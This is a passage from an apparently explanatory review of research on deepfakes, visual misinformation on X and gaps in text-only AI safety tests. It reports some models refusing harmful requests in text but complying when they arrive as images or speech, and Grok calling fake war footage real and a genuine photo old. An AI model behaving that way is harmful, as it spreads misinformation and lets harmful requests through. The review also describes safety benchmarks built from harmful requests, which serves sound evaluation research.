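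Xue and colleagues also found that participants predicted their own scores accurately on average, but overrated themselves compared with other people by 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were more willing to share the clips and more likely to call them human-made. This suggests that people who miss a fake may also be the least inclined to check it, though the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing.

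Xue and colleagues and Shykula and colleagues all played their clips silently, so neither study can show whether sound still helps people spot fakes. A clumsy voice could expose a fake that looks perfect, but the fourth experiment with the presidents suggests that convincing visuals could lead people to accept the voice too. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison of transcripts, audio and video with current fakes.

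Studies of speech alone suggest that the voice is becoming less useful for spotting fakes. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), listeners caught 73% of fakes. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people playing an online game judged real recordings and clips from 138 speech systems. They caught 71% of the fakes, but only 61% of those from commercial services.

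People did even worse with the opening lines of scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), participants were right only 37.5% of the time, and most of them mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The study had only 22 participants, two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so it is weak evidence about voices in general.

A fake may be easier to spot when the voice or accent is familiar. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners did not know the speakers, and that a clone might not fool someone's partner or close friend. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made two deepfakes of the same woman, one with a British accent and one with an Indian accent. Participants in the UK were more likely to think the British-accented version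 was fake. The researchers suggest that flaws are easier to hear in an accent people know well, though they did not test this directly.

### Which flaws lower credibility

People can also find a video less credible without being sure that it is fake. Wegmann and colleagues studied this in three preregistered experiments. Americans watched an educational video about viruses, either the original or a version with one or two changes, and rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable it was.

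In the first experiment, with 333 people, a ghostly copy of the picture drifting over the original lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8, or by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. In the second, with 355 people, the researchers tried a fainter ghost image, an echo on the voice and a one-second delay between picture and sound. None significantly lowered credibility compared with the original. But the echo version scored higher (6.22) than the versions with a ghost image (5.87) or a delay (5.81), so flaws in the picture or the timing may matter more than a slightly unclear voice.

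The third experiment tested deepfakes on 365 people. A synthetic face and voice together lowered credibility from 6.18 to 5.64, or by 0.5 SD. Neither one alone made a significant difference, but with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of either. It therefore can't show whether the effects compound, with the face and voice together lowering credibility by more than the sum of their separate effects.

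Viewers still gave even the full deepfake a high rating. Only 54% of them thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. Viewers also learned as much from the deepfakes as from the original.

Suspicion is a more likely reason for the drop than fluency, the ease of processing that might make video more believable. In all three experiments, people who thought the video had been altered tended to find it less credible. Fluency does not explain the drop, because people found the full deepfake about as easy to process as the original. Wegmann and colleagues collected these data in 2023, using a single video and a face generator that worked at only 256 by 256 pixels. The results show how particular flaws affect viewers, but not how credible a current deepfake would be.

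### Why spotting a fake does not end its influence

A deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen left viewers with false beliefs even though they rated its credibility low. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a stronger case, in which people read beforehand that the video was fake. Their first two experiments used a video of a fictional local official, John Carter, appearing to admit taking a bribe. One version was a deepfake and another a real recording of an actor. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

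In the second experiment, 275 people saw one of these versions. The table gives the share who thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What people read first | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| A reminder that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| A warning that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in the control group. The specific warning therefore helped, but nearly half of those who read it still used the deepfake as evidence. Each cell of the table has only 34 to 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The other two experiments gave similar results, including one with an AI-generated vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat.

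Disbelief in the warning can be at most part of the explanation. In the first experiment, 52 people read the warning and agreed that the video was fake. Of these, 54% still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% in the control group.

Part of this could be reasonable, because the 52 seem to include people who thought the video was only "maybe" a deepfake. Suppose someone is 60% sure the video is fake. She would be certain of Carter's guilt if it were real, and would put the chance of guilt at 30% if it were fake. Her overall estimate should be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 30%, or 58%, so "maybe guilty" is a sensible answer.

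The fictional setting is a more serious problem. Participants judged a made-up man from a made-up deepfake, and some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out, although the participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion.

Spearing and colleagues repeated the test with two groups of 1,250 people in the UK, also using a fictional case. In their deepfake, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made people less likely to think him guilty, but they still suspected him more than people who had not seen the video. Even a warning combined with an introduction that mentioned the witness's fraud convictions removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The researchers suggest that people keep believing the accusation because they dislike gaps in a story, and rejecting it would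 leave them not knowing who was driving.

This explanation would apply equally to a written accusation, and text misinformation also keeps influencing people after a correction. Neither team included a written version, so it is unclear whether sound and picture make the influence harder to undo.

### Doubt about authentic footage

The table on John Carter also shows that warnings can reduce trust in real videos. When the researchers falsely labelled the real confession a deepfake, the share of people who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. A guilty politician could exploit this by dismissing authentic footage as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. The general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people who saw the real video less sure of Carter's guilt, though not significantly more likely to call the video fake. A false label had no significant effect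 in the experiment with the vegan influencer, so the size of the effect may depend on the video.

Seeing a deepfake can have a similar effect. In the fifth experiment by Groh and colleagues, some participants watched an obvious deepfake before the speeches. They voiced suspicion of real speeches 6.3 percentage points more often than people who watched it afterwards. They also suspected more of the fake speeches, but that difference could have been due to chance. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes other experiments in which deepfakes made people trust news and social media less.

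Müller and Choong offer evidence of a change over time. They compared their 2026 game with a similar one from 2021.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |

They conclude that people have become more sceptical, but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The figures support the first claim better than the second. If listeners had remained as good at telling real speech from fake as they were in 2021 and only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in 2026. They caught 71%, so they had also become worse at telling the two apart, as one would expect with better fakes. Some of the real recordings also came from newer collections. If those were harder to recognise as real, growing scepticism may explain only part of the change.

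How much this doubt matters depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 clips in someone's feed are fake, and she judges them as the viewers in *DF26* did. She would catch about 5 fakes and wrongly doubt about 238 real clips. People are probably less suspicious in daily life than in a test where half the clips are fake, so they would doubt fewer real clips but also catch fewer fakes. A media literacy course that only teaches people to doubt more would have the opposite effect, without making them better at telling real clips from fake ones.

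### Why an evaluator cannot reuse last year's score

A credibility score depends on both the fakes and the people who judge them, and both change. A developer who used Wegmann and colleagues' 2023 deepfakes to estimate the risk of a 2026 video generator would probably underestimate it, because newer fakes have fewer visible flaws. But if viewers have become more suspicious since then, the estimate could be too high. A fixed correction for each year wouldn't solve this, because viewers in *DF26* caught from 25% to 77% of the fakes, depending on the generator and how it was used.

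Scores for detection software also go out of date. One detector that Shykula and colleagues tested scored 94.3 on older-style deepfakes and 49.8 on the new ones, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing.

Evaluators therefore need to repeat their tests with people whenever a new generator comes out. They can make the results comparable by showing the same viewers new fakes, authentic clips and a fixed set of older fakes. If viewers start to label more of both the authentic clips and the older fakes as fake, they have become more suspicious. If they judge those clips as before but miss more of the new fakes, the new generator's fakes are harder to spot.

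## What does misinformation with images and video do outside the laboratory?

On the social media platform X, misleading posts with images or video attract more reposts than those without, and those with AI-generated images or video attract the most. But most of the visual misinformation that users flag there is still authentic footage with a false caption. Researchers can count views and reposts, but they have rarely been able to measure how these posts affect people's beliefs or behaviour.

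### Reach and effect per viewer

Unlike participants in most persuasion experiments, people on social media can scroll past a message. The platform decides whose feeds it appears in, and only some of those who stop pass it on. The total influence of a message therefore depends on two quantities:

total influence = number of people who take in the message × average effect on each of them

Suppose the false claim about the mayor and the poisoned tap water circulates as both an article and a video, and each appears in a million feeds. The article shifts its readers' attitudes by 0.10 SD on average, and the video shifts its viewers' attitudes by 0.08 SD. But only 5% of people read the article, while 20% watch the video. The article's total influence is 50,000 × 0.10 = 5,000, and the video's is 200,000 × 0.08 = 16,000. In an experiment that made everyone pay attention, the article would appear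 more dangerous, even though the video has more than three times the influence in people's feeds.

Sharing can widen the gap. If every 100 viewers bring in 50 new ones by reposting, and those bring in 25, and so on, a post that starts with 1,000 viewers ends up with 2,000. If every 100 viewers bring in 75, it ends up with 4,000, so sharing 1.5 times as often doubles the audience.

The formula is a rough guide, because the extra viewers may not respond like the first ones. Someone who stops to watch the explosions may care little about the claim. Misinformation can also do harm while reaching very few people. The people who faked the video call at Arup only had to convince one employee.

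### Does video win more attention?

Video platforms are an important and growing source of news for Americans. Ciccarone (2025) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that more than a third of US adults regularly get news from YouTube, and that the share who get it from TikTok rose from 3% to 20% in five years. These figures don't show that people would choose a video over an article on the same subject.

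In her 2023 doctoral thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Wittenberg found that videos tended to attract more interest and attention than news articles in a collection of political Facebook posts from a five-year period. But when she asked people in an experiment to choose which political media to watch, read or share, they showed no consistent preference for video.

Both results could be right. Facebook may show videos to more people or start playing them automatically, and the organisations that post videos may have more enthusiastic followers than those that post articles. Any of these would give video more attention on Facebook even if people did not prefer it. A platform could then change the reach of video by changing its recommendations, and testing the video alone would not reveal this effect.

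Wittenberg also tested whether the effect of video lasts longer than that of text, as it might if people remember pictures better than words. She questioned over 2,000 Americans just after they saw a political message and again several days later. *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* (Zimmerman, 2023) reports that the effects of video and text both faded slightly, with virtually no difference between them. Attention is therefore a more promising explanation than memory for any extra influence that video has.

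### Which kinds circulate most

Most large studies of visual misinformation on X use Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Users write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) started with 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026. They kept the roughly 152,000 that mentioned an image or video and whose posts were still online. They sorted the posts using keywords and an AI model. When they checked 600 by hand, they agreed with the labels 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the category.

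| Kind of material | Share of image posts | Share of video posts | Ratio among viral images | Ratio among viral videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-context | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

Out-of-context images were almost four times as common as AI-generated ones, and out-of-context videos were almost six times as common. Out-of-context media are also the easiest to make, since they require only an old clip and a new caption. Checking the clip and the caption separately misses them.

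The ratios in the table compare a category's share of viral posts with its share of all posts. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its total likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. A ratio of 1.56 means AI-generated images were 56% more common among viral posts than among image posts in general. They would make up about a quarter of viral image posts (1.56 × 16.3%), while out-of-context images would still make up more than half.

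These shares cover five years, during which AI-generated material has become more common, especially as video. Its volume often jumped after the release of a new generator, such as Sora 2 or Veo 3.1. The table therefore probably understates the current share of AI-generated material.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, give a much lower figure. They studied 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 whose notes users had rated as helpful, and identified 5% as AI-generated. (The paper's summary table lists 12%, but the number of posts and the other averages fit 5%.) Their total includes posts whose notes had nothing to do with a picture, and it misses most of the recent growth.

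Their labels are also less certain. An AI model decided from each note whether the post was AI-generated, and three research assistants then checked 400 posts. They judged 75% of the posts with an AI label to be AI-generated, but also 22% of the others. If the assistants were right, the true share of AI-generated posts would be about 25% (0.05 × 75% + 0.95 × 22%). They often disagreed with one another, though, so this figure isn't reliable either.

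A third study suggests that "out of context" covers several ways to mislead. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, used an AI model to classify 26,979 image posts in seven languages, also from Community Notes. The most common category was "slanted" images, which give a distorted impression of the facts. For example, one post claimed that Apple and Google had banned the Chinese AI app DeepSeek on all devices, and showed a news report about their app stores blocking it in Italy and some other countries. A careless reader might think the report supported the claim, although it did not.

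"Decorative" images, which play no part in the deception, came second. Images that showed a different person, place, time or event from the one in the text came third. Chrysidis and colleagues had only three categories, so they may have counted many slanted images as out-of-context. Borenstein and colleagues judged 79% of a sample of their model's labels correct, and two experts agreed on the main category only 65% of the time, so small differences in these rankings mean little.

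The mix of misleading images and video varies by subject and language. Posts about wars often used footage of another event, and AI-generated images were especially common in posts about technology and science. Japanese posts had an unusually large share of slanted images, many of them with pseudoscientific earthquake predictions. A developer who tested only for faked images and video of politicians would miss much of this misinformation.

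### Why flagged posts are a biased sample

A post enters these collections only if someone sees it, suspects it and writes a note. Chrysidis and colleagues also had to leave out posts that X or their authors had deleted, which may include some of the worst fakes. When Borenstein and colleagues applied their categories to a collection from professional fact-checkers, the most common kind was mismatched images rather than slanted ones. Part of the difference comes from how they chose the sample, and AI images were rarer partly because that collection is older. Fact-checkers and ordinary users also pay attention to different posts.

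The most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing from the flagged posts. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from those posts. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The detection rate for Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, fell from 82% to 62%. None of the six became much more likely to label authentic images as AI-generated, so the newer fakes were harder to catch. If people have the same difficulty, the number of flagged AI-generated posts will grow more slowly than the number in circulation.

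This kind of selection could also make AI-generated posts look more viral than they are. Suppose 1,000 AI-generated posts and 1,000 out-of-context posts appear on a platform, and 10 of each go viral. Users flag every viral post because many people see it. Of the other 990 in each group, they flag half of the out-of-context posts but only a fifth of the AI-generated ones, which are harder to recognise.

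| | AI-generated | Out-of-context |
|---|---|---|
| All posts that went viral | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Flagged posts that went viral | 10 of 208 (4.8%) | 10 of 505 (2.0%) |

A researcher who saw only the flagged posts would conclude that AI-generated posts go viral more than twice as often, when there is no difference. The data from X may have a similar bias. AI-generated videos received their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for out-of-context videos, so they had longer to spread before being flagged. But the bias could also make AI-generated videos seem less viral than they are, if users flag obvious fakes that hardly anyone has shared.

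### What the extra reposts can show about cause

Drolsbach and Pröllochs compared posts while adjusting for the number of followers, the age and verification status of the account, the type of media and the month. AI-generated posts received 10.8% more reposts, 34.2% more likes and 10.3% more views than other misleading posts. They did so even though they came from smaller accounts, with an average of about 586,000 followers instead of 951,000. (The paper's main text swaps these two numbers, but its abstract and summary table agree that the accounts were smaller.)

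Likes increased far more than reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-generated posts drew mostly likes, while out-of-context posts drew more reposts and replies. A like doesn't show that someone believed a post. In a sample of 3,000, entertainment was the subject of 30% of AI-generated posts and 17% of the others, so many people may have clicked "like" because they enjoyed the picture.

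Posts with images received 30.5% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos received 53.9% more. This comparison is limited as evidence that pictures help misinformation spread, because most of the posts without media linked to material elsewhere or reposted something that contained an image or video, so they don't show how text alone spreads. Posts with images also did not get significantly more views, so their advantage came from viewers reposting them more often.

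Even a perfect comparison of this kind could not show that the picture caused the reposts. Dramatic events produce both more footage and more interest, and people who put effort into a fake may also put effort into promoting it. Adjusting for follower counts doesn't remove these differences. A platform could settle the question by randomly showing some users a post with its video and others the same post without it, then counting how many in each group stop and repost it. To measure persuasion as well, it would have to ask users about their views.

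### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated image of smoke rising beside the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense, spread on Twitter (now X). An account with a verification badge that falsely suggested a link to Bloomberg News shared the story, as did the Russian state-backed broadcaster RT, which had more than three million followers, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. The Pentagon's security agency and the local fire department then announced that there had been no explosion (Michigan Public, 2023).

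The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell briefly and recovered within minutes. The New Arab put the drop at 0.29% from the previous Friday's close, and Snopes cited a fall of 0.26% four minutes after a prominent user posted the claim. A Twitter account quoted in PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) called it a "$500 billion market cap swing". That figure is far too high for the drop itself, because the companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, and 0.3% of that is about $100 billion.

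The timing makes it likely that the false report moved the market, but nobody can know what prices would have done without it. The image spread just after trading opened, when prices often move anyway, and a fall measured from Friday's close includes any change before the image. The picture's own effect is also unclear, since it came with a written claim and apparent confirmation from well-known accounts.

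Ten years earlier, a false report without a picture had a larger effect on the stock market. On 23 April 2013, someone took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted "Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". Major indexes lost about 1% within minutes, according to KQED, before the agency and the White House denied the story. International Business Times put the S&P 500's fall at 0.93%, or $136.5 billion. The percentage fall was about three times the one after the Pentagon image.

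The comparison doesn't show that text is more dangerous. An injured president is bigger news than smoke near a building, and traders had good reason to trust the Associated Press. Automated trading may have mattered too. In *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015), the media researcher Tero Karppi warns of unpredictable consequences when computers act on Twitter trends faster than people can respond. But a false claim can move a market without a picture, and in these two cases the source may have mattered more than the modality.

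### Missiles over Tel Aviv

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones. SeeCheck's *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War* reports that on 2 March a Facebook page called Vids Booster posted an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, with a clear notice that it wasn't real. *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026* (Malashenko, 2026) found that an X user posted the clip the next day with an Arabic caption saying that Israel was burning. Iranian missiles did strike Tel Aviv on 3 March, which must have made the fake more plausible.

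The video became misinformation when someone separated it from its notice and gave it a new caption, without changing the footage, so it is as much an example of out-of-context footage as of an AI fake. A company testing whether its generator refused to make war scenes might judge this request harmless. A visible label on the original Facebook post would not have helped people who saw the clip on X.

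Several fake videos of Tel Aviv circulated, and the figures for their reach are easy to confuse. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found one in more than 300 posts, which people had shared tens of thousands of times, according to UNB. Lax (2026), in *‘Tel Aviv Destroyed’*, describes a clip with millions of views. Copeland, in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*, reports "hundreds of millions" of views, but that figure covers all the AI-generated material about the war that BBC Verify examined. View counts also don't show how many people saw a clip, since the same user may see it several times, or whether anyone believed it.

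Some people tried to check the Tel Aviv video by asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, and in many cases it answered that the footage was real. It made the opposite mistake with a genuine photograph of a bombed school in the Iranian town of Minab. For hours, Grok answered that the image was old, and users cited its answers to accuse news organisations of a hoax, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. A chatbot that accepts images can therefore spread misinformation about them without generating any images itself.

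AI-generated clips also circulated alongside fakes that were easier to make, such as mislabelled real footage. The EBU describes a viral video that supposedly showed a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh but really showed the aftermath of a car accident in the city. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that much of the misinformation about the war was older footage.

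X responded by saying it would temporarily suspend creators from its payment programme for posting unlabelled AI-generated videos of armed conflict. The programme pays users partly according to views, so people could earn money from a fake whether or not it persuaded anyone. The reports on Tel Aviv do not measure any panic, changes of opinion or decisions that resulted from the videos. Share prices showed the market's reaction to the Pentagon image minute by minute, but there is no comparable record of what people in Israel or elsewhere did after watching the missile videos.

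### A newspaper's quiz on AI-generated images

By making people doubt authentic pictures, fakes could also change how people use the news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes, chosen at random. One group saw three pairs of pictures and tried to pick out the AI-generated ones. The other group saw authentic pictures and guessed the countries where they were taken.

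Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, while those who took the other quiz got 88% right. Campante and colleagues (2026) report in an update that the AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD and lowered their trust in news outlets and social media by 0.05 SD (0.1 SD in the 2025 paper). Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself also fell slightly.

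Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The researchers could link the quiz to records of visits or subscriptions for about 6,000 people. Readers who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits than the other group over the next three days, and about 1.5% more on average over two weeks. After five months, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscription, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

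Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but good newspapers can limit the damage. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 stories in 100 wrong and social media gets 20 wrong, and convincing fakes double both numbers. Readers should then trust the newspaper a little less, because it gets 4 stories wrong instead of 2. But choosing it over social media now spares them 36 wrong stories per 100 instead of 18, so it is worth more to them.

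Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence about cause than the counts of posts on X. However, the experiment measures the effect of a warning about AI images, since no participant was deceived by a fake news story. About 94% of participants were already subscribers, and they rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3. People who trust no newspaper might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news.

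The concern also didn't last. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, the difference between the groups was −0.02 SD. Judging by the reported statistics, any lasting increase was probably below 0.1 SD, compared with 0.31 SD right after the quiz.

AI-generated images may have little effect on a news outlet if readers don't notice them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image, which was labelled for some participants. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from.

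## What does a text-only safety test miss?

A text-only safety test misses harm that depends on something other than the words, such as whose voice is speaking or whose face is on the screen. It can also make a model look safer than it is, because some models refuse a harmful request in writing but comply when it arrives as an image or speech. This varies by model and kind of harm. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro refused harmful requests more often in speech than in text.

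### How many tests went beyond text

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues surveyed safety evaluations of generative AI systems. Of those they found, 75% targeted text output, four targeted audio and none video. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), by most of the same researchers, extended the search to 15 December 2023 and reports more than 200 evaluations, but still only four for audio and none for video. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues think evaluators concentrated on text because text generators were widely available, not because anyone had shown that harm was less likely in audio or video.

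These counts are three years old, and there seems to be no later count that used the same method. Coverage has clearly grown since. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested guard models, which check inputs or outputs for harmful content, on a suite modelled on the one in Zhu and colleagues' *GuardReasoner-Omni*. Their suite covers text, images, audio, video and some combinations, with 24 tasks on requests but only eight on responses. It doesn't include every available task, but it suggests that researchers have paid more attention to what users send than to what systems produce. *MCBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process visual and audio input together, still describes most multimodal safety benchmarks as tests of vision models.

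The 2023 method would barely capture this growth because it sorted evaluations by the system's output. A test that shows a model a harmful picture and checks its written answer would count as a text evaluation.

### Testing a transcript instead

The easiest way to test audio, images and video is to convert them to text. A tester can run generated speech through a speech recogniser, have a captioning model describe generated images, and treat a video as a series of still images. Existing text tests can then check the resulting text. Weidinger and colleagues call this a valuable first step, and it should catch a generated voice reading out a racist speech.

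A transcript loses the speaker's identity and tone of voice, so "what a generous man" looks like praise even if the speaker is being sarcastic. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) also covers sounds without words, such as screams, and sentences that become harmful when a child speaks them. Its benchmark contains more than 10,000 recordings, and includes harmful ones only if automatic checks of the transcript did not flag them. Because of this selection, the benchmark shows that transcript checks can miss harm, but not how often they would miss it in ordinary use.

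A text-only test misses still more when the output is video. Suppose the mayor organised an appeal for a children's hospital, and a court convicted the appeal's treasurer of stealing the money. Someone asks a video generator for a short news report showing both men. The narrator says, "One of these men organised the appeal. The other emptied its bank account." The narration is accurate, but the treasurer appears during the first sentence and the mayor during the second. The clip is therefore defamatory, because it damages the mayor's reputation by falsely presenting him as the thief.

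| What the tester checks | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | One man organised the appeal and another emptied its account | Passes, because it names nobody |
| Captions of separate frames | A man in a suit outside a town hall, and a man in a suit at a desk | Passes, because neither man is doing anything wrong |
| Transcript and the names of both men | The mayor, the treasurer and an accusation against one of them | Passes, because it fits the true story |
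| Full clip | The mayor's face during the second sentence | Fails, because it accuses the mayor |

Swapping the two shots would make the report true even if the words and images stayed the same, so a tester who recognises both men also has to know when each one appears. A tester could detect the problem from a transcript with names and times, but would have to know in advance that likeness and timing mattered. In another clip, the detail that matters might be a gesture or a sarcastic tone.

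Adding such notes can also give false reassurance about how a model responds to speech. For *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded harmless requests in voices that change what a good answer would be. For example, when a child asks how to drill holes in a wall, a careful assistant should suggest getting an adult's help. When the researchers added the words "The speaker is a child" to the transcripts, the best of three text models took the child into account 92.5% of the time. When models had to recognize the child from the voice, Gemini 3 Pro did so 39.5% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio never did, even though the researchers had reminded them that the voice might matter.

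The text figure comes from whichever model did best, so the gap isn't purely an effect of modality. But the leading models could usually identify cues such as a child's voice when asked directly, yet they responded to the child as if an adult had spoken. A text test would not have revealed this failure, even with perfect notes on the audio.

A text-only test misses less for some voice assistants than for others. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that process sound directly from systems that transcribe speech first and pass only the text to a language model. In systems that transcribe first, the language model never receives the tone of voice, so a text test leaves out little of what it uses. The test still has to include transcription errors, because the language model will respond to those too.

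### Errors that differ between groups

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when the speakers used identical phrases.

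Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and shrank significantly over time in only two sets. The gap also differs between recognisers. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), Google's error rate was 26% for African American speakers and 16% for white speakers, while Amazon's rates were 9% and 7%.

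These errors can make a system look safest where the test works worst. Suppose a voice generator makes 1,000 clips in each of two accents, and 100 clips in each set contain a threat. The test detects a threat only if the recogniser gets three key words right. It gets each word right 81% of the time in the first accent and 65% in the second, and its errors are independent. The test will then find

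100 × 0.81³ = 53 threats in the first accent

100 × 0.65³ = 27 threats in the second accent

The generator seems to make threats half as often in the second accent, although the true rate is the same.

A recogniser can also invent harmful words. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes an earlier test of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on more than 13,000 clips from recordings collected for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer, which is a symptom of aphasia. Whisper has also produced text for 40.3% of clips with no speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Someone using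 Whisper to check generated sound effects could end up investigating words that were never there.

Testing captions instead of the images themselves causes similar problems. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a captioning model that tends to describe people on motorcycles as male. If half of the riders in the generated images were women, and the captioning model called 30% of those women men, a test of the captions would count only 35% of the riders as women. The developer might then try to correct a bias that the image generator didn't have.

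Transcription errors can affect which items enter a test. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips that Whisper transcribed with an error rate above 5%, to make sure the speech was intelligible. This filter removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, but no more than 5.3% for any Chinese accent.

### Reusing a text test in another modality

Developers can also adapt a text test to work directly on images or speech. This saves time and makes results easier to compare, but the adapted test may keep a definition of harm that was already too narrow.

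In 2018, researchers published two benchmarks for social bias, Winogender and WinoBias. They tested whether software that works out whom a word such as "he" or "she" refers to linked certain jobs with men or women. Developers later used them to measure bias in language models generally, and OpenAI drew on the same approach to examine its image generator DALL-E 2. Other researchers built image tests from scratch, but these also measured bias through gender and jobs. Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity that Rauh and colleagues found, 23% measured bias in this way.

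A test like this can reveal that an image generator draws only male programmers. Weidinger and colleagues mention two possible faults that it would miss because they have nothing to do with jobs. A generator might show only Christian churches when someone asks for "a house of worship", or it might show women undressed more often than men in music videos.

Tools for scoring answers can also be a poor fit. Developers usually train hate speech classifiers on conversations between people, such as those on social media, and there is little comparable data on how hate speech arises between a person and an AI system. Rauh and colleagues suggest treating an old test as a starting point and checking what it was not designed to cover before using it on something new.

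The simplest way to reuse a written test for speech is to have a synthetic voice read it out. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard model whose training data included 10,000 written prompts converted this way. Kang and colleagues argue that such conversions add little, because the harm is still in the words. That is a good objection if the aim is to find new harms, but testing a model on both versions also shows whether it responds the same way to the same words in speech and text.

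### Does a model that is safe in text stay safe?

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 972 harmful requests, 439 of them from a text-only benchmark. Each request has 24 versions, which makes 23,328 test items. Four versions use a single modality (text, image, video or audio). Eight combine text with an image, a video or speech, and the other twelve combine text with speech and either an image or a video. The visual part may illustrate the request, show it in writing or do both, and the speech may have background noise.

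A model that doesn't understand a recording can't act on it, which may make it look safe. Suppose a model understands only 50 of 100 spoken requests and gives harmful answers to 20 of them. Its rate of harmful answers is 20% of all requests, but 40% of those it understood. Pan and colleagues use the second figure, after checking whether the model can describe each input. They combine it with the refusal rate in a safety score:

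safety = (1 − h) × (1 + 0.5r) ÷ 1.5

Here h is the share of understood requests that receive a harmful answer, and r is the share that the model refuses. The score ranges from 0 to 1. All the requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 1 even though it would be useless.

To measure consistency, the researchers calculate the standard deviation of a model's 24 safety scores, σ, and convert it:

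consistency = e^(−5σ)

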